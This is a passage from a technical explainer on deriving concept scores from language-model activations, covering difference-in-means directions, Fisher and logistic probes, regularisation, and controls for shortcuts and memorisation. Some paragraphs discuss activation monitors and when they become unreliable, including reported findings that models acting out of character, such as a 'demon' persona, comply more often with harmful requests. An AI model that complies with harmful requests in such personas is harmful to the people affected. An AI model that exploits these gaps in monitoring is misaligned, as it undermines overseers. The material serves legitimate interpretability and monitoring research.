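In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built scores for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models, to compare them with the models' own numerical ratings. For wellbeing, each model answered 20 to 24 neutral questions under an instruction to be happy and again under an instruction to be sad. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, then averaged the results separately for the happy and sad responses.

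Let μ₊ be the average activation of the texts with the property and μ₋ the average of those without it. The basic recipe is then

w = (μ₊ − μ₋)/‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

score = w·(h − m), where m = (μ₊ + μ₋)/2

Dividing by ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ gives w a length of 1. Subtracting the midpoint m sets the zero point so that, on average, texts with the property score as far above zero as texts without it score below. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) uses the same midpoint as its origin. A text that scores zero is halfway between the two averages along w, but it is not necessarily neutral.

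The researcher still has to choose a layer. Martorell and Bianchi chose the layer that best separated another 40 texts, half expected to score high and half low. They measured separation as the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a group. Separation ranged from 1.54 to 6.29 across models and concepts. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, these values correspond to AUROCs of 0.86 and almost 1. The values are slightly inflated because they chose the layer using the same 40 texts.

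Models don't always follow an instruction to show a trait, so some researchers filter the responses. To compute an altruism direction in Qwen 2.5-7B, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) had another model rate each response from 0 to 100. The average included only pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

The number of texts needed depends on how much the activations vary. If each set has n independent texts and a coordinate has variance s² within each set, the random error in the difference has variance 2s²/n in that coordinate. These errors add up across coordinates. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and Sadeghi and Becker reported that their average variance was about 0.01. With 20 texts per set, the error is a vector of length about 2.0, compared with 0.64 for 200 texts. Twenty texts therefore give a good direction only if the real difference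 between the averages is considerably longer than 2.

### What the subtraction cancels

Matched pairs can reduce this error. Suppose an activation is roughly a sum of parts for topic, style and the property of interest. If a happy and a sad response answer the same question, their topic parts are similar and mostly cancel in the subtraction. If the happy texts are instead about holidays and the sad ones about hospitals, the difference includes that contrast in topic. Matching can't remove anything that regularly accompanies the property, though. For example, if the happy responses contain more exclamation marks, the difference also reflects exclamation marks.

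Matching the two sets of texts very closely can also produce a direction that works on similar pairs but generalizes poorly. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, built pairs from a correct program and a copy of it with one bug inserted. The resulting direction was 83.3 percent accurate on new pairs of this kind. But when they used it to pick the correct program from four candidates for tasks in BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, it succeeded 19.6 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A direction built from correct programs and independently written failures succeeded 56.7 percent of the time. The gap was smaller on HumanEval, a collection of simpler problems, where the first direction succeeded 47.6 percent of the time and the second 52.8 percent.

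The researcher also has to choose which texts to subtract. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first representing how emotional a text is and the second how positive it is. Neutral texts average (0, 0), happy texts (3, 1) and sad texts (3, −1). Subtracting the neutral average from the happy one gives the direction (3, 1), on which happy texts score 10 and sad texts 8, both far above neutral texts at 0. Subtracting the sad average instead gives (0, 2), on which happy texts score 2, neutral texts 0 and sad texts −2. The second direction leaves out emotionality because happy and sad texts share it, whereas the first keeps it. Subtracting neutral texts therefore suits a question like "is this text emotional in a happy way?" only if sad texts are rare.

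Some properties have no natural opposite. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common solution, which is to subtract the average of the whole dataset, including the texts with the property. This sounds like a different contrast, but it gives the same direction as subtracting the average of the remaining texts. If a fraction p of the texts have the property, the overall average is pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, and

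μ₊ − (pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋) = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

Only the length changes. The composition of the remaining texts still matters, because they define what it means to lack the property.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Texts without the property average (0, 0) and texts with it average (2, 1). Within each set, the first coordinate has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated.

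The difference in means is (2, 1). If we don't normalise this vector or move the zero point, a text at (x, y) scores 2x + y. The average scores of the two sets are 0 and 5. The variance of the scores within each set is 2² × 4 + 1² × 0.25 = 16.25, so the standard deviation is 4.03 and the averages are 5/4.03 = 1.24 standard deviations apart.

If the scores in both sets are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(1.24/√2) = 0.81, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The √2 appears because AUROC depends on the difference between the scores of two random texts, one from each set, and this difference has twice the variance of one score.

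The first coordinate contributes 4 of the 5 points between the averages, but also 16 of the 16.25 units of variance. The second contributes little to either, but on its own it would separate the sets by 1/0.5 = 2 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.92. The difference in means separates the sets less well than the second coordinate alone because it is the direction along which the averages are furthest apart, which need not be the direction along which the sets overlap least. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with two sets that overlap considerably on the line through their averages, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

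The vector (2, 1) still correctly describes how the average activation moves when the property appears. In Yao and colleagues' terms, it is a displacement, but the recipe uses it as a list of weights.

### Variants

The smallest version of the method uses one pair of prompts. Activation Addition, a steering technique that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes, works this way. With a single pair, nothing averages out, so every difference between the two prompts enters the direction. With many pairs, averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting the two sets' averages, provided that each text belongs to exactly one pair. Pairing then affects the direction only by influencing which texts are chosen.

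Another variant takes the first principal component of the paired differences, which is the axis along which they vary most. Researchers usually centre the differences first by subtracting their average. If every pair runs from negative to positive, that average is the difference in means, so centring removes the signal. In the two-dimensional example, with pairs drawn at random, the component would be (1, 0) and the separation 1.00 standard deviations. Reversing half of the pairs before centring avoids this and gives roughly (0.98, 0.18), with a separation of 1.09. Both separations are smaller than the 1.24 from plain subtraction, because noise in the first coordinate shifts the component towards that axis. The component's sign is also arbitrary, so the researcher needs labelled examples to decide which end is positive.

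Ribeiro and colleagues found the same ordering in practice. In one set-up on BigCodeBench, the difference in means picked the correct program in 69 to 72 percent of tasks, depending on the model, while the principal component did so in 61 to 66 percent. They also varied the prompt, the tokens they read and the model. The difference in means was better on both benchmarks, but the best option for each of the other choices depended on the benchmark.

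Martorell and Bianchi divide each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's variance within the poles. In the example, this changes (2, 1) to (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), so the score now depends mainly on the second coordinate, which varies less. A full covariance adjustment also accounts for correlations between coordinates.

Nguyen and Leng's method, SAND (Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences), scales each pair's difference to length 1 before adding them up, so that every pair counts equally. Suppose three pairs have differences of (12, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Their average is (4, 0.67), which points mostly along the first axis because the first difference is much larger than the others. SAND gives (1, 2), which points mostly along the second axis, as two of the three differences do.

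They derive this by assuming that the normalised differences follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around the true concept direction u. This distribution is the counterpart of a normal distribution for directions, and it gives a unit vector x a probability density proportional to e^(κu·x), where κ measures how tightly the directions cluster. The product of the densities of all the pairs is proportional to e^(κu·Σx), which is largest when u points along Σx, the sum of the normalised differences.

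A second version of SAND divides each difference d by ‖Cd‖ instead of by its own length, where C is the unembedding matrix with its average row subtracted from every row. ‖Cd‖ is proportional to the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes d would cause through the logit lens. A pair therefore counts for less if its difference would change the relative logits a lot.

Normalising the differences limits the effect of a single extreme pair, but it also discards their lengths, which can be informative. When two texts hardly differ in the property, their difference is short and mostly noise, yet SAND gives it the same weight as a clear contrast.

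### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark used the difference in means to look for a truth direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", translations of Spanish words, and comparisons between numbers from 51 to 99. They added negated statements and combinations with "and" or "or", and borrowed three messier sets of statements from earlier work. They read the activation at the full stop, because swapping activations between prompts had shown that this position affected whether the model later labelled the statement true or false.

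In the two larger models, directions often transferred between topics. For example, directions built from both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly. Across all the datasets, the difference in means did worse than trained probes in the smallest model and about as well in the other two.

Adding the opposites of statements to the training texts improved transfer. The true statement "Beijing is in China" contains two closely associated names, so a direction built from such statements may detect association instead of truth. Negation reverses this relationship, since "Beijing is not in China" contains the same names but is false. When the training texts include both forms, the names in the true statements are no longer more closely associated than those in the false ones.

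Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their directions only detected probable text. They built a direction from non-factual passages that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. This direction classified the Spanish translations well, because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in that dataset. It did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, such as the negated ones. The activations therefore differ between true and false statements in some way other than plausibility, but the statements were too uncontroversial to show whether that difference reflects truth or common belief.

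They then gave the model two labelled translations and a false third one, added a truth direction to the activations at the end of the third, and measured how far the model's output shifted towards "true". A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the output favoured "true" as strongly as it does for a true statement.

| Texts behind the direction | 13B, trained probe | 13B, difference in means | 70B, trained probe | 70B, difference in means |
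|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The difference in means had a larger effect than the trained probe in every row, and the gap was much wider in the 13B model. For pushing true statements towards "false" in the 70B model, the trained probe did slightly better with the two city datasets.

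Two details weaken the comparison. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. For a trained probe, this makes the push equal to the projection of the difference in means onto the probe's direction, which is never longer than the difference in means. Part of the advantage of the difference in means may therefore come from a stronger push. In the last row, a direction built from probable text also changed the model's verdicts almost as well as the truth directions did, so a large effect on the output is not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

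Later work has narrowed the claim that models have a general truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes at every layer of four newer models. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements about cities was nearly perfect on similar statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, meaning it ranked almost every false negation above every true one. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Truth directions for arithmetic and for counting cities appeared only in later layers, and asking the model to judge correctness also changed the directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes from seven datasets and found their directions largely perpendicular. Both studies used trained probes, so a difference in means might transfer somewhat better, but Marks and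 Tegmark's results now look limited to simple factual statements at well-chosen layers.

### Emotions and characters

Recent projects use differences in means to track a model's emotions or character through a conversation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions from the average for each emotion. This cancels anything that all the emotional stories share, so a "happy" score measures happiness relative to the other emotions.

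These directions sometimes responded to features unrelated to emotion, so the team also collected emotionally neutral texts and found the main axes along which their activations vary. Removing those axes from the emotion directions made the scores less noisy from token to token.

Applying the logit lens to a direction makes it partly readable, like a word list. For example, the direction for "desperate" raised the logits of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", although no one had chosen those words.

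The scores also correlated with the model's choices, which are separate from the emotional stories. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and ranked the activities by how strongly it preferred them. The score for "blissful" on an activity's description correlated with this ranking at 0.71, and the score for "hostile" at −0.74. These are two examples from 171 emotions.

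Where in the text the score is read also matters. Across eight prompts, emotion scores at the colon just before the model's reply correlated at 0.87 with the average scores during the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. The scores mostly followed the emotion relevant to the current passage, and the team found no direction that tracked a character's lasting mood.

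Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) scored how close a model is to its usual character in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate or a ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activation over the roles from the average when the model answered as itself. They then simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The score stayed near its usual level when the user wanted help with code or writing, and fell when the user discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own awareness.

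After the model gave a first reply in some role, the score predicted how often it would comply with a harmful request on the next turn. The correlations were between −0.39 and −0.52, with higher scores meaning closer to the Assistant. The role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon complied more often. A low score therefore shows that the model is acting out of character, but not which character it has taken on.

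Trait directions may also change with the role the model plays. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* built directions for traits such as assertiveness while the model played different personas, and found that the direction for the same trait differed between personas. A score built on the default assistant may therefore be least reliable when the model departs from that character, which is when someone monitoring the model would most want an accurate score.

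### Unwanted differences and large coordinates

The main objection to subtracting averages is that the resulting direction includes every systematic difference between the two sets. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes such directions as entangled because they mix several concepts. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) took ten concepts, sorted the example prompts into five topics, and built a dataset in which about 90 percent of the examples came from a single topic. The difference between a concept's average and the average over all concepts then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's direction, so the topic accounted for 72 percent of that difference's squared length.

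The simplest remedy is to give both sets the same mix of topics, lengths and styles. If the topics are labelled, the researcher can also compute the topic's direction and subtract that component from the concept direction. Xenos and colleagues' method works without topic labels. It keeps only the part of the difference that lies along axes where the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. This reduced the similarity with the topic to 0.071 and recovered most of the lost steering performance. However, the method depends on the unwanted variation also appearing in the other concepts' texts. If only the happy texts are long, the happiness direction will include length, and the researcher has to notice the problem by reading the texts or testing the score on short ones.

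Many language models have a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest, and these can also dominate the direction. Suppose the first coordinate in the two-dimensional example becomes 100 times larger. The averages are now (0, 0) and (200, 1), and the variance of the first coordinate is 40,000. The second coordinate still separates the sets by 2 standard deviations, but the difference in means gives it almost no weight, so the separation along that direction falls from 1.24 to 1.00 standard deviations.

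Dividing by the variance, as Martorell and Bianchi do, solves this problem. The weight on the enlarged coordinate becomes 200/40,000 = 0.005, a hundredth of its earlier value of 0.5, so every text keeps exactly the score it had before. But the researcher has to estimate thousands of variances as well as two averages. With 20 texts per pole, some coordinates will vary very little by chance, and dividing by their variances gives them too much weight. Adding a small constant to every variance before dividing reduces this problem, but the researcher then has to choose the constant.

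## Training a linear classifier on activations

When a score only has to tell two kinds of text apart, a natural choice is a linear probe, which fits its weights to labelled examples to separate them as well as possible. It needs the same data as a difference in means, but uses the variation within each set as well as the averages. This variation shows which differences are reliable, so the probe can discount a direction along which texts with the same label differ widely for unrelated reasons.

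Three kinds of linear probe are common. The Fisher discriminant uses a formula to adjust the difference in class means for variation within each class. Logistic regression searches for the weights that best predict yes-or-no labels, and ridge regression predicts ratings on a scale.

### The Fisher discriminant

Let Δμ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference in means. Let Σ_W be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each coordinate varies among texts with the same label and how the coordinates vary together. The Fisher discriminant is the direction w that maximises

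(w·Δμ)²/(wᵀΣ_W w)

The numerator is the squared gap between the two sets' average scores, and the denominator is the variance of the scores within a set. The ratio is therefore the square of the separation used in the previous section. It is largest when

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹Δμ

In the two-dimensional example, the averages were (0, 0) and (2, 1), and the two uncorrelated coordinates had variances of 4 and 0.25. Multiplying by Σ_W⁻¹ divides each coordinate by its variance, which gives the direction (0.5, 4) from the previous section. The average scores are 0 and 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 5, the same gap as before, but the variance within each set is 0.5² × 4 + 4² × 0.25 = 5 instead of 16.25. The separation therefore rises from 1.24 to 5/√5 = 2.24 standard deviations, and the AUROC rises from 0.81 to Φ(2.24/√2) = 0.94.

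Rescaling the axes shows why no other direction does better. If we divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, the averages become (0, 0) and (1, 2), and each set has the same spread in every direction. The best direction is then (1, 2), along which the averages are furthest apart, and the separation is the distance between them, √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. In the original coordinates, the score along this direction is 1 × (x/2) + 2 × (y/0.5) = 0.5x + 4y. The Fisher discriminant is a difference in means taken after equalising the spread.

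Correlations between coordinates can help too. Suppose the first coordinate rises with both positivity and length, and the second only with length. If positive and negative texts are equally long, their averages might be (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the difference in means ignores the second coordinate. If both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.8). It subtracts most of the effect of length, which raises the separation from 1.00 to 1.67 and the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

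Ignoring these correlations can weaken a probe. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect whether three small models had answered trivia questions correctly. On validation data, the Fisher discriminant had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.77. Dividing only by each coordinate's own variance, which ignores the correlations, lowered the range to between 0.52 and 0.65.

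The output of the Fisher discriminant is a projection, so its zero point and unit are arbitrary. If both sets follow normal distributions with the same covariance, setting w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ and choosing a suitable offset makes the score the log-odds that the text has the property, and no other score has a higher AUROC. In the example with two equally large sets, the log-odds are 0.5x + 4y − 2.5. A text at (2, 1) has log-odds of 2.5, or a probability of 92 percent. Real activations meet these assumptions only approximately. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) rejected normality for activations of true and hallucinated answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset they tested.

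### Logistic and ridge regression

Logistic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the two sets. It treats the score w·h + b as the log-odds and chooses w and b to minimise the average of

log(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b)))

over the training texts, where y is 1 for a text with the property and −1 for one without it. A positive text that scores 2 adds 0.13 to the total, and a positive text that scores −2 adds 2.13, so confident mistakes are costly. To turn a score s into a probability, the researcher computes 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Scores of −3, 0 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 5, 50 and 88 percent.

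These probabilities depend on how common the property was in the training texts. Researchers often train on equal numbers of positive and negative texts, but a monitor might be used to detect something that occurs in one conversation out of 100. If the activations for each kind of text have the same distribution as in training, the correct log-odds for the monitor are lower by log 99 = 4.6. A score of 2 then corresponds to a probability of 7 percent instead of 88 percent.

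For graded labels, ridge regression minimises

Σ(w·h_i + b − r_i)² + α‖w‖²

where r_i is the rating of text i, and α sets a penalty on large weights. The output is a predicted rating, in the same units as the labels. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses this method to predict how often a model detected each of 500 concept vectors, with 5,376 numbers per vector. On held-out vectors, the predictions accounted for 44 percent of the variance. The best α was about 15 million, which shows how wide a range a researcher may have to search. Because the penalty shrinks the weights, the predictions also tend to be closer to the average rating than the true ratings are.

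### More dimensions than examples

There are often fewer labelled texts than activation coordinates, which causes a problem for both kinds of classifier. Reblitz-Richardson, for instance, had 64 training sentences and activations with 2,048 coordinates.

A probe with so many weights can usually separate the training texts perfectly, and logistic regression then has no finite solution, as Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPTOR*. Once every text is on the correct side, doubling w and b lowers the loss on every text, so the weights can grow without limit. As they grow, the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, even for texts where such confidence is unjustified.

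The Fisher discriminant fails because Σ_W has no inverse. The 64 training sentences vary around their two averages in at most 62 dimensions, so the measured variance is exactly zero in at least 1,986 others. Along any direction with zero variance, all the training sentences with the same label get the same score. Such a direction looks perfectly reliable only because the sample is too small to show how sentences vary along it.

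Regularisation reduces the problem by limiting how far the weights can follow the training data. For the Fisher discriminant, the researcher adds a constant λ to the variance in every direction before inverting the matrix, which gives

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. Along an axis of Σ_W with variance e, the formula divides the difference in means by e + λ instead of e. Axes with variance far above λ are still discounted, but all axes with variance far below λ are treated alike, so a variance that is tiny by chance no longer produces an enormous weight.

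When λ is 0 and Σ_W has an inverse, w_λ is the Fisher discriminant. When λ is very large, the differences between variances no longer matter, and w_λ points along the difference in means. The two methods are therefore opposite ends of one scale. In the two-dimensional example, with the first weight set to 1, the scale looks like this:

| λ | Direction | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (1, 8) | 2.24 | 0.94 |
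| 1 | (1, 2) | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 4 | (1, 0.94) | 1.43 | 0.84 |
| Very large (difference in means) | (1, 0.5) | 1.24 | 0.81 |

In this example, a larger λ only does harm because we assume the variances are known exactly. When they are estimated, too small a λ gives weight to noise, and the best value is usually somewhere in between. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, to compare models whose activations differ in scale. At λ = τ, the formula gives equal weight to the measured covariance and to one with the same total variance spread equally in every direction. Detection in their models was best near λ = τ.

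The other two probes, ridge regression and logistic regression, fit on almost the same scale. If the ratings in ridge regression take only two values, one for each set, the ridge weights point exactly along w_λ, with λ proportional to α. Researchers also add a penalty on ‖w‖² to logistic regression, which guarantees a finite solution. As that penalty grows, the logistic weights turn towards the difference in means as well. If the two sets are linearly separable, then as the penalty shrinks to zero, the weights approach the direction that leaves the widest gap between the nearest texts of the two sets.

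How much a penalty helps depends on the amount of data. Lee, Seo and Lim had between about 4,000 and 20,000 texts per dataset, and activations with roughly 4,000 coordinates. Adding a strong penalty raised the average AUROC of logistic regression from 0.928 to 0.952.

Bhandari and colleagues show how much data is needed without such regularisation. In Llama-3.2-3B, whose activations have 3,072 coordinates, Σ_W has about 4.7 million separate numbers. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, estimates of it would range from 0.37 to 1.94 with 20,000 texts, and from 0.90 to 1.10 with their full set of 1.22 million. Using the full set instead of the smaller one raised the Fisher discriminant's AUROC on test questions from 0.557 to 0.610. After that, tuning a similar kind of regularisation added at most 0.01 in any of the three models.

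A probe that fits its training texts perfectly can still work well on new ones. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), the probes had 400 training examples and at least 2,048 coordinates, so they could fit every label, but logistic regression still had a held-out AUROC of exactly 1 in 67 percent of the tests. On easy distinctions, almost any direction that separates the training texts will also separate new ones. The choice of penalty matters more when the distinction is hard or when the direction will also be used for something else.

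### A sound training procedure

The researcher first divides the data into training, validation and test sets. Related texts, such as sentences from one document, messages from one user or the two halves of a matched pair, must go in the same set. Bhandari and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each trivia question, so splitting the answers at random would have put nearly identical texts in different sets. They split the questions instead, and kept at most one correct and one wrong answer per question in the test set so that no question counted too heavily.

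Next, the researcher standardises each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the penalty falls more heavily on coordinates with small values, because they need larger weights to have the same effect. The averages and standard deviations have to come from the training texts alone, or information about the test texts leaks into the probe.

If the activations are standardised, a strong penalty makes the weights approach the difference in standardised means. Converting the weights back to the original coordinates divides by the standard deviation a second time, so the result is close to Δμ divided by each coordinate's variance, as in Martorell and Bianchi, rather than Δμ itself. Also removing the correlations before training can make the probe perform worse. When Lee, Seo and Lim did this, the AUROC of their logistic probe fell from 0.952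 to 0.790, probably because this step magnifies directions with little variance, which contain mostly noise.

The researcher then uses the validation texts to choose the penalty and the layer. A researcher who tries 32 layers and reports the best test result will overstate the accuracy, because some layers do well by luck. When data are scarce, researchers can use nested cross-validation instead of setting aside a fixed validation set. Lee, Seo and Lim divided their data into five parts, held out one part at a time for testing, and chose the layers by a second round of cross-validation within the other four.

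Gao and colleagues choose the penalty separately for each model, layer and concept, then refit the probe on the training and validation texts together. Across six models and six datasets, these probes were 3.1 percentage points more accurate at the best layer than probes with a fixed penalty. Their directions were also more stable. When the researchers repeatedly dropped 20 percent of the texts and refitted, the median similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the fixed penalty. The difference in means was even more stable, since an average changes little when some texts drop out.

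The last step is calibration, which checks whether the probabilities mean what they appear to mean. Among texts to which a calibrated probe gives 80 percent, about 80 percent should have the property. A common correction is Platt scaling, which *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) writes as

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The researcher fits a and b on labelled texts that the probe was not trained on. For example, if a = 0.5 and b = 0, a probability of 95 percent becomes 81 percent. The correction leaves the order of the texts and the AUROC unchanged as long as a is positive. Any threshold for acting on the score also needs testing on texts other than those used to choose it.

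Calibration on one dataset may not carry over to another. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports calibration curves for probes that estimate whether a conversation is high-stakes. The probes mostly gave lower probabilities than GPT-4o's judgements warranted, and the size of the error differed between datasets. A user who needs probabilities rather than a ranking should therefore label some texts from the intended setting.

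### Building matched examples

The training texts matter at least as much as the fitting method. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for writing pairs of texts that are meant to differ in the concept but in little else. They applied it to ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

The researchers started with a written definition of each concept. They labelled examples independently, compared their decisions with the definition, and revised the definition two or three times. They then took 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from old books as templates. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without it, both following the template's sentence structure. In one template, Miss Anstice says she wants the girls to understand something. The version with ambition is: "I aim to reach a million followers this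 year," announced Jake confidently. The version without it is: "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.

Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o label every text again with a second prompt, because a generator doesn't always produce what the prompt asks for. Its labels matched human labels on 92 to 98 percent of several hundred examples per concept. The researchers kept only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels, which also made the classes equal in size. They then removed pairs containing words that name the concept, such as "ambitious" and "aspire". This left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept, split into 70 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing.

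One study trained probes at every layer of seven models. In layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, probes that read the last token were 91 percent accurate for ambition, 90 percent for investigation, 96 percent for democracy and 95 percent for envy. Other models gave similar results.

One of their comparisons suggests that the pairs were not as closely matched as intended. They also trained an ambition probe on the average of the starting vectors, before the first layer has combined information from different tokens, and it was 87 percent accurate. This average depends only on which tokens occur in a text, so the ambitious and unambitious texts must have differed in vocabulary even without the obvious words. The probe on the full model's activations did better, but much of its 91 percent accuracy may come from words that tend to accompany ambition, like "reach".

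The instructions for the negative texts also limit what the probe measures. GPT-4o had to make these texts irrelevant to the concept and avoid its opposite. The ambition probe therefore learned to distinguish ambition from unrelated topics, and its accuracy is only weak evidence of whether it can distinguish an ambitious character from one who is content with what they have. The same model wrote the training and test texts, so the results also don't show how well the probes would work on human writing.

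### Memorised labels and control tasks

Critics object that a successful probe may have learned the task itself rather than found a property the model represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task that Wang and colleagues use. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

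| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was hardly more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising random labels, which is a good reason to prefer a linear probe. But the linear probe also learned most of the random labels, so linear probes can memorise too. Penalising large weights, training on fewer examples and using smaller networks could all raise selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, did not consistently raise it.

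As a different control, Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the labels of their training texts and tested the resulting probes on the real labels, where accuracy fell to about 50 percent. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because any probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 50 percent on real ones, however much it has memorised. Their other control is more informative. They reduced each activation to its position along a few main axes, computed from the original templates so that the concept could not influence the choice of axes. In layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, an ambition probe with only 40 weights was 78 percent accurate. A probe that small has little room to memorise thousands of texts, although memorisation could still account for some of the full probe's 13-point advantage in accuracy.

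For a score that applies to whole texts, random labels for words may be the wrong control, and the researcher has to work out what else the probe could memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning lets the model recover an answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the step. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among activations from the same step. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than the step number.

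*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that success on a control task is not due to the probe alone. Random word labels are easier to learn when the activations make words easy to identify, so a difference in selectivity between two models or layers may reflect the activations as much as the probes. For whole texts, splitting the data by source is a simpler safeguard against memorisation. For example, if no film has reviews in both the training and test sets, memorising which films people liked will not improve the test result.

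### Shortcuts in the labels

Splitting by source doesn't help if the same irrelevant feature accompanies the label in every source. A probe can be more vulnerable to this than a difference in means, because it gives more weight to features that predict the label reliably. Suppose the two-dimensional example has a third coordinate that records exclamation marks, with a gap of 0.5 between the class averages, a variance of 0.01 and no correlation with the other coordinates. The difference in means is then (2, 1, 0.5), and the exclamation marks contribute 0.25 of the 5.25 points between the average scores, or 5 percent. The Fisher discriminant is (0.5, 4, 50), and the exclamation marks contribute 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. If new texts have no exclamation marks, most of the gap between the probe's average scores disappears.

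One response to a shortcut is to treat it as a flaw in the data and fix the data. A researcher can easily test a suspected shortcut by measuring how well it predicts the label on its own. In the three datasets Lee, Seo and Lim used, answer length predicted hallucination with AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61, far below the 0.95 of their probes. This rules out length as the main explanation, but a researcher can only run such a check for a shortcut that someone has thought of.

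Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove a whole class of shortcuts. A probe trained on correct and wrong answers might learn, for example, that wrong answers tend to be longer. The researchers therefore added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was appropriate. Each word followed half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so an answer's length alone could no longer predict whether the word was appropriate.

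Most of the tests of this used small neural networks instead of linear probes. In Gemma-2-2B, a network trained on ordinary labels did slightly better than one trained on the new labels when tested on new questions from the same collection (AUROC 0.769 versus 0.759). On a different collection, it did worse (0.654 versus 0.745). This is consistent with the ordinary labels encouraging a shortcut, but the two networks also read different tokens.

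The method protects linear probes better than neural networks. A network could still use the shortcut by predicting from an answer's length that it is wrong, then combining that prediction with whether the added word is "False". Bhandari and colleagues did not test whether their network did this. A linear probe cannot combine length and the added word this way, because its score is a sum of separate contributions. It can succeed only if the model's activations already contain some information about whether the word and the answer fit together.

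## Turning many token scores into one score per text

Most users want a single number for a text, but each of the three methods gives a score for every token at every layer. The researcher has to decide which scores to use and how to combine them. These choices can change which of two texts scores higher, even if the concept direction stays the same.

### Pooling rules

Let s_t = w·h_t + b be the score at one layer of token t in a text of T tokens. The table applies five common pooling rules to two texts. Text A has token scores of 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1, and text B has a score of 1.0 at all four tokens.

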